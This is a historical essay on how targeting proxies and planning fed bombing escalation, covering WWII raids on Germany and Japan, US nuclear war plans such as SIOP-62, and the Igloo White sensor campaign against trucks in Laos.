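The Allies missed an opportunity by not bombing Germany's electric power stations. Power was short throughout the war, and destroying 45 large stations would have removed almost 40% of capacity. The Allies held back partly because they believed that the German grid could switch power from one region to another.

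The comparison between industries is not quite fair, because the bombing force grew. The Allies dropped 481,400 tons on Germany in the second half of 1944, against 150,700 in the whole of 1943, so the monthly rate had risen more than sixfold. Attacks on bearings might have achieved more with the larger force. The growth came from the supply of aircraft and the demands of the invasion, so it is little evidence that the analysts influenced the scale of bombing, and the ranking of targets mainly affected where the bombs went.

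### From aircraft factories to Japanese cities

The Americans prepared early to burn Japanese cities. In 1943 the Army built copies of German and Japanese houses at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, furnished them and dropped incendiary bombs on them. Observers graded each fire by how hard it was to put out, with the worst class for fires beyond control within six minutes. Analysts combined such results with maps of each city's building density and firebreaks to estimate how many tons of bombs would start more fires than the local brigades could fight. The Committee of Operations Analysts included urban industrial areas among its recommended targets in November 1943 and again in October 1944.

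The first long-range raids from the Mariana Islands, in November 1944, nevertheless targeted aircraft factories. The bombers flew at about 30,000 feet, and fewer than 10% of their bombs hit the target areas. On 9 March 1945 the Americans changed their method and sent B-29 bombers to drop incendiaries on Tokyo at night from around 7,000 feet. The 1,667 tons they dropped burned 15 square miles of the city and killed or injured about 185,000 people. A raid of similar size on Nagoya two days later burned only two square miles. Within ten days the bombers had burned 31 square miles of four cities.

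The Americans lost 22 aircraft in 1,595 sorties over those ten days, a loss rate of 1.4%, compared with 3.6% on earlier missions. Losses had halted the raids on Schweinfurt, but commanders had no such reason to stop bombing Japan.

Staffs measured progress in square miles burned, which they could trace on photographs within days. They used this area as a proxy for lost war production and the willingness of Japan's leaders to surrender, neither of which they could see. It had some connection to both. Many small workshops making parts for larger factories stood among the houses, and plants with fewer than 250 workers accounted for half of Tokyo's industrial output. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's July 1946 report on Japan estimated that by July 1945 damaged plants in 39 cities were working at 27% of their 1944 peak, and undamaged ones at 54%.

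But some of the factories that burned may already have lacked the materials to produce anything. By 1945 Japan had lost most of its merchant fleet, many refineries had no oil, and many steel mills had too little ore. The US Strategic Bombing Survey estimated that the blockade alone would have cut war production to 50–60% of its peak by August 1945. Actual industrial output in July was about 40% of its peak. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, but they suggest that bombing cut output by another 10 to 20 percentage points, far less than the burnt area would imply.

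In mid-June the Americans moved on to smaller cities. They attacked Kagoshima, Omuta, Hamamatsu and Yokkaichi on the night of 17 June, and in July they bombed Tsuruga, a port of about 31,000 people. Over the whole campaign they aimed 104,000 tons of bombs at 66 urban areas, about 70% of the tonnage that B-29s dropped on Japan.

### Why the raids reached small towns

The supply of aircraft and bombs is the most convincing explanation for the pace. After the March raids the bombers had almost run out of incendiaries, and the fire raids paused. Monthly tonnage tripled from 13,800 tons in March to 42,700 in July, and commanders planned for 115,000. By June little was left to burn in the biggest cities, so the growing force needed other targets.

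The supply of bombs does not explain why they were dropped on towns, because the railways were another possible target. The US Strategic Bombing Survey calculated that 650 sorties carrying 5,200 tons of bombs could have cut the Japanese railways into five isolated zones, stopping the movement of coal and much of the food. That was about an eighth of the tonnage dropped in July 1945, and keeping the lines cut would have taken another 7,800 tons a month. The Survey judged that attacking the railways would have destroyed the economy more efficiently than bombing cities and factories one by one. The railway campaign had only just begun when the war ended.

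Commanders had reason to prefer towns to bridges because crews could attack a town at night or through cloud, but needed clear daylight to attack a bridge. Urban areas had also been an approved type of target since before the first raids from the Marianas, so commanders did not have to make a new case for attacking smaller ones.

Counting results in square miles probably made the extension to small towns easier to accept. A square mile of a provincial town counted for as much as a square mile of Tokyo's workshops, so the reported results could keep rising even if each raid did less harm to the war economy. The target list had a similar effect. Burning a city removed the need to bomb it again, which is balancing feedback for that city, but the bombers then moved to the next city on the list. As with the police officer in the urn model, the loop could move the bombers from place to place without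 adding to their number. Total tonnage rose because more aircraft and bombs were delivered. The extension to small towns was an escalation in territory and in what forces could expect to strike. Policy and supply together explain most of that escalation.

### Sherry's argument about technique and purpose

In *The Rise of American Air Power* (1987), which *Kill Chain* summarises, the historian Michael Sherry argued that American airmen were so confident in precision bombing that they felt little need to examine what it achieved. By 1944 analysts on both sides of the Atlantic were calculating working hours lost per ton of bombs. One British evaluation treated a bomber as an investment that a single sortie over a German city could repay, with "clear profit" from then on. Sherry called this outlook "technological fanaticism". He argued that people became so absorbed in improving the technique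 that they stopped asking what the bombing was for, but he did not claim that anyone had set out to destroy for its own sake.

Planners of the fire raids had tested bombs on furnished houses and estimated tonnages in detail, yet an attack on the railways, which required fewer resources, came almost too late to matter. *The limits of destruction* (Christensen, 2020) describes how Strategic Air Command, which controlled American nuclear bombers, carried area bombing into its atomic planning after the war.

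*Kill Chain* also cites William Thomas, who argues that officers had been turning experience into standard procedures for decades, so analysts did not impose this way of thinking on the military. His argument addresses who was responsible more than it answers Sherry, and a stronger reply is that commanders did argue about purpose. Eisenhower chose railways over oil because he wanted to get an army ashore. In the Pacific, planners debated whether bombing and blockade could force a surrender, and decided it was safer to choose targets assuming they would have to invade.

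The raids also did some of what their supporters hoped. In interviews after the war, 19% of Japanese said they had come to doubt victory by March 1945, and 68% said they had by just before the surrender. More than half of the doubters named conventional air attack as the main cause. Food was running short and Japan was losing battles in the same months, so the raids were not the only cause. Japan's leaders could also have fought on against their people's wishes. Even so, the commanders had a purpose and some grounds for thinking that the raids served it.

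Sherry's argument holds up better as a criticism of how commanders compared methods. Once the fire raids were burning large areas with few losses, commanders had little reason to ask whether fewer bombs on other targets would achieve as much. The Survey only partly supports him, because it recommended attacking the railways by day and continuing to burn cities at night and in bad weather.

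## Nuclear target lists and the demand for weapons

After 1945, American planners continued to rank enemy industries and bases, now as targets for atomic bombs. The United States never carried out the resulting plans, so escalation in this section means growth in the numbers of planned strikes and available weapons.

A target list and an arsenal could form a loop in which each makes the other grow. A longer list, or a stricter standard for destroying the places on it, raises the number of weapons the air force says it needs. If the government builds them, planners can assign the new weapons to targets they had left out, and the list grows again. This case is simpler than the wartime ones in one respect, because no bombs fell and the Soviet Union had no strikes to respond to. It could still respond to the arsenal by building more bases and missiles, which would lengthen the American list.

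### How intelligence lengthened the list

A 1948 American plan called for dropping 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities in thirty days. The historian David Rosenberg explains in a paper for the Naval Historical Center's *More Bang for the Buck* (1994) that planners chose cities partly because they had so few bombs. In August 1950, a year after the first Soviet atomic test, the Joint Chiefs of Staff made the Soviet ability to deliver atomic bombs the top-priority target. Planners therefore had to find airfields, and by 1955 they had identified about 960 as potential targets.

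The Strategic Air Command (SAC) set out its weapons needs in *Atomic Weapons Requirements Study for 1959* in June 1956. The National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University, published the study in 2015. It lists more than 1,100 airfields and more than 1,200 cities in the Soviet bloc. The two highest-ranked airfields were Bykhov and Orsha in Belorussia. Some months earlier, a CIA bulletin had reported that Western attachés had seen jet bombers at Bykhov and possibly at Orsha, which may explain the ranking. The attachés were unsure whether the bombers were heavy or medium, and even the heavy type could not reach the United States and return.

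SAC also counted targets that it had not yet located. It had 2,345 actual aim points, the spots where crews would aim their weapons, and added 1,055 based on "projected intelligence". Some of these were places analysts knew about but could not locate precisely, and others were guesses about future Soviet bases. SAC could not yet attack these places, which made up nearly a third of the 3,400 aim points, but it included them in its request for weapons. The study also contained a second list, for a restricted supply of weapons, with only 1,209 aim points. The Soviet bases were the same in both versions, so the difference suggests how strongly the supply of weapons could affect the number of aim points.

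| Year | Targets in American plans | Weapons | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1948 | 70 cities | 133 in the plan | 2.7 million |
| 1955 | 134 major cities, about 960 airfields | 2,280 in the stockpile | 60 million |
| 1961 | 1,060 aim points | 3,240 in the plan, over 22,000 in the stockpile | 285 million |

The table shows growth but not its rate, because the rows count different things and one aim point could cover several installations. The last death toll is also uncertain. Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) gives a lower estimate for the 1961 plan: 108 million Soviet, 104 million Chinese and 2.3 million Polish deaths.

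### How a probability became a number of weapons

Planners did not assume that one weapon would be enough for one target. Let p be the chance that a single weapon arrives and destroys its target. If each weapon succeeds or fails independently of the others, the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each weapon has a 0.6 chance of destroying a target, two weapons together have a 0.84 chance and three have a 0.936 chance. A commander who raises the required chance from 0.8 to 0.9 therefore needs three weapons instead of two for every such target.

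| Required chance of destruction | Weapons per target at 0.6 each | Weapons for 1,000 targets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2 | 2,000 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 3,000 |
| 0.97 | 4 | 4,000 |
| 0.99 | 6 | 6,000 |

The demand for weapons can thus triple without a single addition to the list. In February 1961 Herbert York, the Pentagon's director of research, explained this to Robert McNamara, the new secretary of defense. According to Burr (2004), in *The Creation of SIOP-62*, York said that lowering the requirement from 90% to 70% would halve the force, and raising it to 99% would double it. The formula agrees. Solved for n, it gives

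n = log(1 − P) ÷ log(1 − p)

Ignoring rounding to whole weapons, raising the required probability of destruction from 0.9 to 0.99 doubles the number of weapons needed per target, n, whatever the value of p, the probability that a single weapon destroys the target. Lowering the requirement from 0.9 to 0.7 reduces n to 52% of its value at 0.9.

The assumption that weapons hit or miss independently matters a good deal, because if analysts have the wrong location for a missile site, every weapon aimed at it will miss. If the chance of such a mistake is 20%, adding weapons cannot raise the chance of destroying the site above 80%.

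SAC planned to use several weapons on a target because some bombers would turn back, the enemy would shoot others down, and some bombs would fail to explode. Crews had returned to the German oil plants when photographs showed repairs. SAC expected the decisive phase of a nuclear war to be too short for that, and its 1956 study ruled out relying on a second attack after damage assessment. The planners therefore included the repeat strikes in the first attack, and these would go ahead whether or not the first weapon had worked.

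### The first integrated plan

By the late 1950s the air force, navy and army each had nuclear weapons and often planned to hit the same places. In 1960 President Dwight Eisenhower approved a single target list and attack plan, and a joint staff led by General Thomas Power, the commander of Strategic Air Command (SAC), prepared both. One argument for putting the staff at SAC's headquarters was that SAC had computers. A navy inquiry that October concluded that SAC used computers for less than 5% of its targeting work.

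The result was the Single Integrated Operational Plan for fiscal year 1962, or SIOP-62, which took effect on 1 April 1961. From a database of about 4,100 installations, the staff selected some 2,600 and grouped neighbouring ones into "target islands", each of which a strike on a single aim point was meant to destroy. The whole force would have delivered 3,240 weapons to 1,060 aim points in the Soviet Union, China and their allies, about three for each. A smaller force on high alert would have delivered 1,706 weapons to 725 aim points.

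The Joint Chiefs' guidance is partly censored, but as Burr (2007) reconstructs it in *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill*, planners had to reach a 90% chance of severe damage to nuclear forces and a 90% chance of destroying half the industrial floor space in urban targets. A separate rule required at least a 75% chance that the necessary weapons would reach the point of release. Burr reports that the staff exceeded this minimum, averaging 85%, which raised the number of weapons the plan needed. By the formula, raising every target from 75% to 85% would take about 37% more weapons. The staff at first sought 97% for 202 aim points.

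The plan also grew as weapons became available. In October 1960 the alert force had 1,459 weapons for 654 targets. Six months later it had 17% more weapons and 11% more aim points, so planners used the additional weapons both to hit new places and to hit each place harder. By then the staff was revising the plan almost constantly to include new weapons, and SAC was about to put half of its bombers on alert.

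General George Decker, the army's chief of staff, objected in January 1961 that the nuclear war plan, SIOP-62, reflected the "capability of the forces made available" more than any precise objective. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961), a briefing from that September, comes close to confirming this by defining the plan as the best use of American atomic forces in the initial attack. A plan defined this way has no natural limit, because every new weapon adds to the forces available.

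### Kistiakowsky's review

George Kistiakowsky, a chemist and Eisenhower's science adviser, went to SAC's headquarters in November 1960 to examine the plan before it was final. He brought two assistants and a letter from the president authorizing him to ask for what he wanted. He thought the plan was the best anyone could expect in the time available and should go into effect, but he criticized the rules behind it.

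Kistiakowsky questioned whether the damage criteria led to "overkill", meaning destruction beyond any military purpose, and so created an unjustified demand for more forces. The staff used the same target list for striking first and for striking back. He thought it excessive to send five weapons at a military target in retaliation, presumably because the Soviet bombers might already have left. He also found the destruction from a first strike by the alert force so extensive that he doubted the need for the rest of the forces.

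Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the navy, observed that buildings in Hiroshima that were left unusable and never repaired would not have counted as sufficiently damaged under the plan's criteria. When McNamara asked how many weapons the planners would assign to a city like Hiroshima or Nagasaki, they told him three, each with a yield of 80 kilotons. The bomb that destroyed Nagasaki had a yield of 22 kilotons.

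Eisenhower told his naval aide that the briefing "frightened the devil out of me", and he wondered whether SAC could strike each target once instead of ten times. He left office two months later without changing the plan. The air force's first reply, in March 1961, avoided the main criticisms and disputed a statistical comparison in an appendix.

### Fire and fallout

Kistiakowsky also noticed that the planners counted only blast damage. They left out fire, radiation and fallout, and scored any weapon that missed its target as zero. Burke pointed out that the misses would "kill a lot of Russians and Chinese".

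Fire was the largest omission. *It Is Certain There Will be Many Firestorms* (Burr, 2004) summarises *Whole World on Fire*, in which the historian Lynn Eden conservatively estimates that mass fires would double the damage from modern nuclear weapons. She traces the neglect of fire to the Second World War, when air force analysts learned to measure what blast did to buildings. By the early 1950s they had given each type of structure a vulnerability number, from which they could predict blast damage fairly well, but they considered fire too dependent on circumstances to predict. Their tests then produced little evidence that might have changed their minds. Before a test in Nevada in 1953, for example, technicians made a wooden house highly fire-resistant so that they could see what the blast did to it.

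In June 1961 the planning staff defended its choice to leave out fire, arguing that firestorms "may or may not occur". There is some sense in this, because a planner who has to guarantee 90% destruction should be careful about counting on an effect that varies with the weather. But leaving fire out of a casualty estimate makes the forecast of deaths too low.

Leaving fire out of damage calculations also increased the demand for weapons. If counting fire raised each weapon's chance of success from 0.6 to 0.7, two weapons would give a 0.91 chance and meet the 0.9 requirement without a third. In November 1960, Thomas Gates, McNamara's predecessor, had a letter sent to Power making the general point that considering only blast might have raised requirements unrealistically. Lynn Eden argues that omitting fire led the United States to build far more weapons than its objectives required.

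In 1983 the physicists Harold Brode and Richard Small argued that fire damage could be as predictable as blast damage. The planning staff ended the research in the early 1990s. The staff's deputy director, Vice Admiral Michael Colley, explained that "fire is gravy". His remark suggests that the staff saw no need for a calculation showing that fewer weapons would be enough.

### Whether planning drove the arsenal

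Rosenberg made the main argument that the loop existed in his 1983 article "The Origins of Overkill". In his account, SAC's independence let it draw up ever longer target lists, intelligence estimates supplied the entries, and the lists justified requests for weapons. He wrote that Eisenhower came to see the plan as potentially "an engine generating escalating force requirements". Admiral Roy Johnson, deputy director of the planning staff from 1961 to 1963, similarly recalled in a 1980 interview that overkill had built up SAC's prestige and created the need for more forces and a larger budget.

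SIOP-62 came too late to have driven the growth of the stockpile from about 12,000 weapons in 1959 to over 22,000 in 1961, since the Joint Chiefs approved the plan only in December 1960. Any effect of targeting on that growth must have come from earlier work, such as SAC's 1956 study. That study shows what SAC wanted, but not why the government built what it did.

Rosenberg himself names other causes in his 1994 paper for the Naval Historical Center. He calls Soviet conventional superiority in Europe and the Soviet atomic bomb the two greatest external factors. Newer bomb designs also contributed because they needed less fissile material per bomb. Soviet forces cannot fully explain the demand for weapons, however. In September 1961 McNamara put the number of operational Soviet intercontinental missile launchers at 25 to 50, while the American plan had more than 3,000 weapons.

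Rivalry between the services created pressure both to cut and to raise weapons requirements. The army and navy attacked SAC's requirements in a joint critique in 1957, but both had budgets to protect, and the navy was developing its own Polaris missile submarines. Army leaders were themselves contemplating a total requirement of 151,000 nuclear weapons in 1956 and 1957, including 104,000 for the battlefield.

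Presidential policy probably matters more than Rosenberg's image of an engine suggests. Eisenhower believed that the more terrible war looked, the better it would deter the Soviet Union, and he knew that limiting the arsenal would help Democrats who accused him of weakness. In November 1958, after a briefing on a plan to hit every Soviet city of more than 25,000 people, he complained of "100 per cent pulverization". Yet in February 1960, although Kistiakowsky was privately horrified, Eisenhower approved the targeting concept behind SIOP-62 and so accepted the main inputs to a calculation whose results he disliked.

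Soviet forces and Eisenhower's policy can explain why the United States wanted thousands of weapons, but they explain less well why planners assigned an average of three to each aim point. Feedback between the target list and the arsenal is a more convincing explanation for that. Documents show that planners used targets to justify requests for weapons and that new weapons were added to the plan. It is harder to establish that SAC's requests led to production, because presidents and secretaries of defense could refuse them.

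### Refusals and cuts

In *Recommended Long Range Nuclear Delivery Forces* (1961), a memorandum for President Kennedy, McNamara rejected about $10 billion of air force and navy proposals for the next five years. He wrote that the extra forces ran into "strongly diminishing returns" and would destroy few additional targets. The probability formula shows why. If each weapon has a 0.6 chance of destroying a target, the second adds 24 percentage points to the chance of destruction and the fifth adds less than two. This kind of calculation had supported the demand for weapons, and McNamara used it to argue against more of them. He still recommended additional Minuteman missiles and six more Polaris submarines.

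He had less success with the plan itself. The next version, SIOP-63, offered five attack options, two of which spared cities at first. But it kept the 90% requirement for nuclear sites and assigned about 80 weapons to greater Moscow. By June 1964, according to the National Security Archive's *US Nuclear War Plan Option Sought Destruction China Soviet Union Viable Societies* (2018), the standard for the most important nuclear targets was 95%. Under the formula, going from 90% to 95% requires about 30% more weapons for each of those targets.

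The target list wasn't cut deeply until the early 1990s, when General Lee Butler, SAC's last commander, oversaw a review that removed most of the targets. The arsenal shrank in the same years, which is consistent with fewer targets justifying fewer weapons. But the Warsaw Pact and the Soviet Union were also breaking up, which removed many of the targets and much of the reason for the weapons, so the cuts don't show that a shorter list would have reduced the arsenal on its own.

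## Counting a tool's own output: sensors and trucks on the Ho Chi Minh Trail

The United States never carried out its nuclear plans of the early 1960s, so nobody could compare them with results. The Air Force did have nightly results from southern Laos, where from 1968 to 1972 it attacked North Vietnamese trucks on the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a network of roads and tracks that supplied communist forces in South Vietnam. Sensors and computers helped find the trucks. Commanders' main proxy for the campaign's success was the number of trucks that its own aircrews reported destroying.

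Such a count could feed escalation if high claims won the campaign more sorties and the extra sorties produced still higher claims.

### A barrier to replace the bombing of the North

The sensors began as part of an attempt to limit bombing. By January 1966 Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor who advised the Pentagon, had concluded that Rolling Thunder, the American bombing of North Vietnam, had failed. According to Nalty (2005), in *The War against Trucks*, Fisher proposed a line of barbed wire and mines to slow the movement of men and supplies into the South. The line would also create targets for aircraft, so this first version still relied on bombing, but in a different place.

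That summer Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, asked a group of scientists to assess the idea. They worked through the Jason Division, which organised short studies by outside academics at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research institute near Washington. George Kistiakowsky, who had reviewed the nuclear war plan in 1960, was one of the leaders. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004) recounts that the scientists told McNamara on 30 August that the bombing had had "no measurable direct effect" on Hanoi's ability to support the war in the South. They recommended scattering mines and sensors along the trail to reveal trucks and soldiers for aircraft to attack. They estimated the cost at about $800 million, excluding the aircraft, and warned that the North Vietnamese would probably trick the sensors, sweep the mines and build new roads.

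The study supported a decision McNamara had already largely made. He had given the Army money to develop the equipment, and on 15 September he put a general in charge of the project without waiting for the Joint Chiefs of Staff to comment on the scientists' report. He estimated that every additional thousand sorties a month over North Vietnam would cost $20 million, lose four aircraft and their crews, and barely affect the enemy. He also thought the bombing was an obstacle to negotiations. Yet in October he recommended only that President Lyndon Johnson hold Rolling Thunder at its existing level while the military built the barrier, so in practice the barrier was an addition to the bombing.

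In 1967 the Americans began building a ground barrier just south of the border between the two Vietnams, but North Vietnamese artillery disrupted the work and the barrier was never finished. The sensors in Laos began operating that December. Johnson stopped the bombing of most of North Vietnam on 31 March 1968 and of the rest on 1 November. That month the Air Force began Commando Hunt, a series of seven campaigns against the trail, timed to the dry and wet seasons.

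According to a book for Air University by Earl Tilford, a historian and former Air Force intelligence officer, American aircraft flew 4,700 bombing sorties over southern Laos in October 1968 and 12,800 in November. Improving weather accounted for part of the increase. Within weeks of the halt, the Americans were bombing southern Laos about as heavily as they had bombed North Vietnam in 1966, when the rate reached about 12,000 sorties a month. Tilford puts the total dropped on Laos by the end of the war at three million tons, three times the total for North Vietnam.

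### From a sensor to an air strike

The system of sensors, relay aircraft and computers was called Igloo White. Aircraft dropped the sensors along roads in strings of five or six, so that at least three in each string would survive. Acoustic sensors, adapted from the Navy's submarine-hunting buoys, hung in trees by parachute or stuck in the ground, and picked up engines and voices. The most common sensor was a 25-pound seismic spike that buried itself and detected vibrations in the ground. The network had about 20,000 sensors. Their batteries ran down after a few weeks, so aircraft had to keep dropping replacements.

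The signals were too weak to reach the ground station directly, so converted airliners circled within range day and night, in eight-hour shifts, and relayed them to a surveillance centre at Nakhon Phanom, an air base in Thailand. About 400 people worked there. Two IBM 360-65 computers, the most powerful then available, stored the position of every sensor and could locate a signal at once. Analysts then had to separate trucks from false alarms caused by wind, thunder and animals, especially frogs.

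When the sensors in a string went off one after another, the order gave the convoy's direction and the intervals gave its speed. If sensors 200 metres apart went off 48 seconds apart, the trucks were moving at 15 kilometres an hour and would reach a bend two kilometres past the last sensor in eight minutes.

The centre passed its prediction to an airborne command post, a C-130 transport whose controllers called in the attack. In good conditions aircraft might arrive within five minutes, and the sensors updated the convoy's position during the approach. The aircraft bombed a stretch of road with weapons that covered a wide area, because the sensors could not show exactly where each truck was.

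Most detections never led to an attack. Project CHECO (2020), a wartime Air Force study now online, estimated that during Commando Hunt III, in the dry season of 1969–70, the centre passed only 4% of the truck movements it processed to the command post. It held back the rest to avoid overwhelming the controllers, who passed about an eighth of the reports they received to aircraft. Roughly one detection in 200 reached a crew, and this information accounted for less than 1% of the trucks that crews claimed.

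From October 1970 the centre could radio aircraft directly. In March and April 1971 it passed on about 30% of the movements it processed, and crews who used the information made about 20% of all truck claims. But Project CHECO cautioned that nobody knew how many trucks the same crews would have found on their own.

In a programme called Commando Bolt, aircraft waited near long strings of sensors and bombed when the computer expected trucks to pass a chosen point. Between October 1970 and April 1971 they made 2,586 strikes on moving trucks. Crews reported 338 trucks destroyed, about one for every eight strikes, along with 1,460 fires and secondary explosions. They may have destroyed more, because weather completely hid the results of nearly 40% of such strikes over a slightly different period. If no trucks came while an aircraft was waiting, it bombed a fixed target the centre had chosen that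 day, so the sensors affected where these aircraft bombed more than whether they did.

### How crews counted trucks

Gunships, which were cargo aircraft fitted with guns, claimed by far the most trucks per flight. At the height of the last campaign, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Ho Chi Minh Trail* (2005), the large AC-130 gunship averaged 8.3 trucks destroyed or damaged per sortie, while fighters averaged 0.3. The AC-130s carried infrared equipment and low-light television cameras, and they found most of their targets without help from the surveillance centre.

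A crew circling a jungle road at night could seldom tell whether a truck would run again, so the Air Force used rules to turn what crews saw into a count. Tilford describes these rules.

| What the crew reported | How the truck counted |
|---|---|
| Hits from 7.62-mm or 20-mm guns | Damaged |
| Fuel or cargo exploding after a hit | Destroyed |
| A direct hit from a 40-mm gun | Destroyed |
| A 40-mm shell landing within a few metres | Damaged |

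In 1971 the Air Force tested the gunships on a range at Bien Hoa in South Vietnam. Hits from their 40-mm guns often did only superficial damage, and near misses "hardly ever flattened tires". Analysts then revised the claims from Commando Hunt V, the campaign of the 1970–71 dry season. They cut the number of trucks destroyed by about a third, from 16,266 to about 11,000, but raised the number damaged from 4,700 to 8,000, so the combined total fell by only 9%.

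Air Force officers also had doubts about the truck count. The Project CHECO study cites a draft briefing from April 1971 on the count's credibility and another from May on confirming the claims with photographs.

Late in 1971 the Air Force began fitting AC-130s with a 105-mm howitzer, which let crews fire from farther away. Tilford writes that the howitzer also raised the number of trucks claimed, because even near misses counted. The number could therefore rise when the guns changed, whether or not more trucks were out of action.

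### Claims, imports and the truck stock

To estimate real losses, analysts at American intelligence agencies counted 75% of the trucks reported destroyed and 25% of those reported damaged, to allow for repairs and pilots' mistakes. The CIA's *North Vietnam's Trucks and the War* (1972) compares the resulting estimates with estimated imports. The claims in the table cover both North Vietnam and Laos, and the figures are rounded to the nearest hundred.

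| Year | Claimed destroyed | Claimed damaged | Estimated losses | Estimated imports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 400 | 500 | 400 | 3,500 |
| 1966 | 4,000 | 3,700 | 4,000 | 4,700 |
| 1967 | 6,000 | 2,900 | 5,300 | 6,800 |
| 1968 | 11,200 | 4,200 | 9,500 | 4,700 |
| 1969 | 6,900 | 3,200 | 6,000 | 6,800 |
| 1970 | 8,000 | 4,900 | 7,200 | 5,900 |
| 1971 | 17,800 | 7,300 | 15,200 | 4,000 |
| Total | 54,300 | 26,800 | 47,400 | 36,400 |

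The size of North Vietnam's truck stock provides a check on these figures. The CIA (1967) estimated that the country had 11,000 to 12,000 trucks at the end of 1965. Adding the 32,900 it imported over the next six years gives 44,000 to 45,000. By early 1972 the agency put the stock at 18,000 to 23,000, so North Vietnam could have lost 21,000 to 27,000 trucks in those years, including those that wore out or crashed. The discounted estimate for the same six years is about 47,000, roughly twice as many.

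Either the discount was far too small or the import figures were far too low. For the discounted losses to be right, North Vietnam would have had to import at least 20,000 more trucks than the CIA estimated, an increase of about 60%. The CIA acknowledged that imports might be understated, and it had little information on shipments from China. But the claims for 1971 look especially doubtful. Losing 15,200 trucks and importing 4,000 would have cut the stock by about 11,000 in one year. Yet in October 1971 North Vietnam had about 6,000 trucks in its storage parks, the most the CIA had ever noted.

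Critics have sometimes overstated the discrepancy. Tilford compares the claims with some 6,000 trucks that the CIA supposedly believed existed in all of North Vietnam, but the agency's 1972 estimate of the total was at least three times that. A year's claims could also exceed the stock and still be true, because new trucks kept arriving. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the CIA's formula threw out 75% of pilots' claims, but the formula actually kept 75% of the trucks reported destroyed. Its estimate of losses comes to 58% of all the trucks that crews claimed to have destroyed or damaged.

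The CIA had doubted the approach before Commando Hunt began. Its *Evaluation of alternative programs for bombing North Vietnam* (1967) estimated that North Vietnam had imported at least 4,400 trucks in 16 months and lost about 3,400. It also judged that the roads in southern North Vietnam had so much spare capacity that bombing them would almost certainly not reduce the flow to the South below its existing level.

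### How the North Vietnamese responded

Air Force records show how quickly North Vietnamese crews repaired the roads. During Commando Hunt V, bombs brought down a landslide 200 yards long and 20 to 30 feet high across a road near the border. The North Vietnamese cleared it in a day, even though every fighter-bomber strike planned for that area in those 24 hours targeted it. They also cut bypasses, floated supplies down a river and moved anti-aircraft guns onto the trail. On 1 January 1971 they fired missiles at B-52 bombers near one of the passes. The B-52s then avoided the main roads there for almost two weeks, and large amounts of supplies got through.

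Recordings from the acoustic sensors show that soldiers found some of the devices. The Air Force played a Senate committee a tape of men chopping down a tree to reach a sensor caught in its branches, then a crash and screams as the tree fell on them. On another recording, a sergeant tells a soldier to climb up and fetch a sensor's parachute because he wants the cloth for his girlfriend's dress.

Evidence that the North Vietnamese deceived the sensors is weaker. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that they drove animals along the trail and hung buckets of urine in the trees, presumably to fool a chemical sensor that detected sweat and urine. It gives no date, place or unit for either trick, so both are best treated as anecdotes. A false signal could have sent aircraft to an empty road, but it would not have directly raised the count of trucks destroyed, because that count came from what crews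 reported seeing.

Roads without sensors were probably a greater problem for the Americans. The North Vietnamese built one or two miles of new road a day even at the peak of the bombing, and in 1972 their tanks reached South Vietnam without the system detecting them.

### Whether the count brought more bombing

The timing suggests that truck counts did not cause the largest increase in bombing. Sorties over southern Laos nearly tripled in November 1968, before Commando Hunt had produced any count. The halt to bombing in North Vietnam had freed the aircraft, and the dry season was beginning. The political decision to halt that bombing therefore explains the increase better than feedback from truck counts does.

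Later figures also count against a strong loop. Crews claimed about 6,000 trucks destroyed or damaged in the dry season of 1968–69 and 10,000 in the next. If high claims had won more sorties, the effort should have grown in the summer of 1970. The CIA's *Logistics Impact of Interdiction Operations in South Laos* (1970) instead reports that tactical attack sorties from June to September fell from 29,500 in 1969 to 14,400 in 1970. B-52 sorties rose from 1,100 to 2,400, which partly made up for the reduction. Claims of trucks destroyed still went up by about 25%. A weak loop is still possible, since the Americans were withdrawing from Vietnam and might have cut sorties even more if the claims had been low.

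There is better evidence that the count influenced how the Air Force divided its aircraft. An internal document of 1968, quoted by Tilford, compares enemy soldiers killed per sortie in South Vietnam with trucks destroyed or damaged per sortie outside it. It calls both figures productivity and presents them as a way for staffs to compare the two efforts. On that reasoning, higher truck claims would favour sending more aircraft to Laos. But the document shows only how some officers thought and does not record an order to move any aircraft.

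Something similar may have happened with the aircraft in Laos. Gunships were considered the best truck killers, so planners sent them to the most promising roads, where weather and enemy guns allowed, and sent the B-57G bombers to less promising ones. Crews on busier roads would find more trucks, which would raise the gunships' scores and give planners more reason to keep sending them there. This could happen even if the number of sorties didn't rise. It is harder to show that the scores brought in more money. They may have helped the gunship programme, but Tilford argues that enemy defences were the main reason for developing new gunships.

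Bombing also created a need for more bombing by changing the ground. In Commando Hunt V, about 27 B-52 and 125 fighter-bomber sorties a day struck four small areas near the mountain passes. After about a month, the bombs had broken up the soil so thoroughly that the North Vietnamese could clear a new road through it fairly quickly. As traffic picked up, planners looked for ways to attack more often. One headquarters suggested sending the B-52s in smaller groups, which would have raised the number of attacks by about half without adding bombs. Strategic Air Command would not approve this until it had studied how well the smaller groups could protect themselves.

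By January the bypasses had forced the Americans to spread their strikes over more places, and for the first time in the campaign more supplies entered Laos than in the same month a year earlier. This had the beginnings of reinforcing feedback, because the strikes made later strikes less effective and planners responded by trying to attack more often with smaller groups of B-52s. But these groups would have dropped no more bombs in total, and in February the aircraft left to support a South Vietnamese invasion of Laos.

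### The Air Force's defence

General William Momyer, who commanded the Air Force in Vietnam from 1966 to 1968, later wrote that the campaigns were meant to slow traffic until the enemy could no longer get enough supplies for sustained operations, and had never aimed to stop it all. In 1970 the CIA judged that the summer's attacks had destroyed few supplies, but thought a better measure was how much they had raised the cost of moving supplies and how many people they had tied down repairing and defending the roads. On this view, the campaign could have done some good even if the truck count was badly wrong, and the count was a poor guide to whether the campaign was working.

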